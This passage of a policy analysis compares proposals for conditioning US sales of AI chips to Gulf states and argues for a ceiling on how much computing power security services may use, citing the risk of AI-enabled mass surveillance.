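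An operator also needs physical control of its site. Some reports suggest that the United States would build and run any Saudi enrichment plant as a "black box" that Saudi staff could not enter. The Arms Control Association warns that Saudi Arabia could seize such a plant if relations broke down. An American data centre in the Gulf faces the same risk, though its owner could first erase the data and withdraw its software.

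### Proposals for conditional sales

Several analysts have called for stricter terms on the Gulf sales, but most of the enforceable conditions they propose protect American technology rather than the people living under the buyers' governments.

Pablo Chavez's plan for CSET is the most detailed. He would judge buyers by their alignment with Washington, the intended use, the quality of their institutions and the size of the project. Agreements between governments would set limits on use, a Commerce Department programme for approved data centres would provide audits and reports, and companies would handle daily enforcement through their contracts with each other. In countries with weak oversight, he wants American control written into the contracts and monitoring of the chips while they run.

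Chavez's plan contains a rights condition, since he names mass surveillance as a use that could pose unacceptable risks. But he defines those risks by American interests, and would refuse access only if officials could not reduce the risks to American technology and security. He would have buyers declare how they intend to use the chips, but concedes that the Commerce Department's programme would not necessarily show officials how operators allocate computing power or train models. A false declaration could therefore go unnoticed.

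His warning about "drift" applies to human rights too. He imagines an operator with 100,000 licensed chips that adds a few thousand at a time, until the site is one that no American official has assessed. The customer list could change in the same way. A data centre that began with hospitals and banks could add the traffic police, then the interior ministry, without any single change seeming to require a new review.

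In War on the Rocks, Kody McKinley proposes human-rights audits with published summaries. The audits depend on American financing and cloud credits, which rich Gulf buyers can do without. His strongest penalty, the automatic snapback, covers Chinese suppliers and other restricted parties but not surveillance.

The foreign-policy analyst Alexander Langlois would reject any deal that violates basic human-rights standards, but he does not propose a way to check how the chips are used after delivery. He also doubts how well pressure works. When Biden pressed the UAE over a suspected Chinese military facility at one of its ports, work on the facility stopped, but the UAE continued to move closer to Beijing.

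| Proposal | Security conditions | Rights conditions | Means of checking rights conditions | Penalty for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chavez | Detailed | Intended-use test that covers mass surveillance | Declarations, audits, monitoring | Possible under contracts or licences, not specified |
| McKinley | Detailed | Acceptable-use standards | Human-rights audits | Loss of financing or credits, by implication |
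| Langlois | General caution | No deal that breaches basic standards | None specified | Refusal before the sale |
| Egan | Detailed | None specific to the Gulf | None | None |

### A condition based on who holds the chips

A workable condition would limit how much computing power the security services can use, because inspectors can count chips and identify customers more easily than they can judge what the chips are used for. Washington could set a single ceiling for the police, intelligence agencies and armed forces, including computing power they rent from G42 or use through contractors. American operators or independent auditors would check the customer lists, and deliveries of new chips would stop automatically if a buyer refused an audit.

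A ceiling of 1,000 chips would not protect dissidents the state already watches. By the earlier estimates, about 230 chips could run AI agents that follow 100,000 people closely, and 1,000 could transcribe most of the country's calls. But the ceiling would be far below the 25,500 chips needed to profile every resident. Officials would have to lower it as chips and software improved.

The UAE might reject such terms, as it rejected those for the F-35. But its alternative would be weaker this time, because China cannot match American chips in quality or quantity, while France could offer a capable fighter jet. A ceiling would also be a smaller concession than a general promise to tolerate critics, and commercial customers could use as much computing power as before.

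Washington would first have to change its July 2026 rule, which lets the Emirati armed forces and interior ministry import unlimited numbers of chips without a licence. While that rule stands, a ceiling in G42's licence for the same chips would achieve little.
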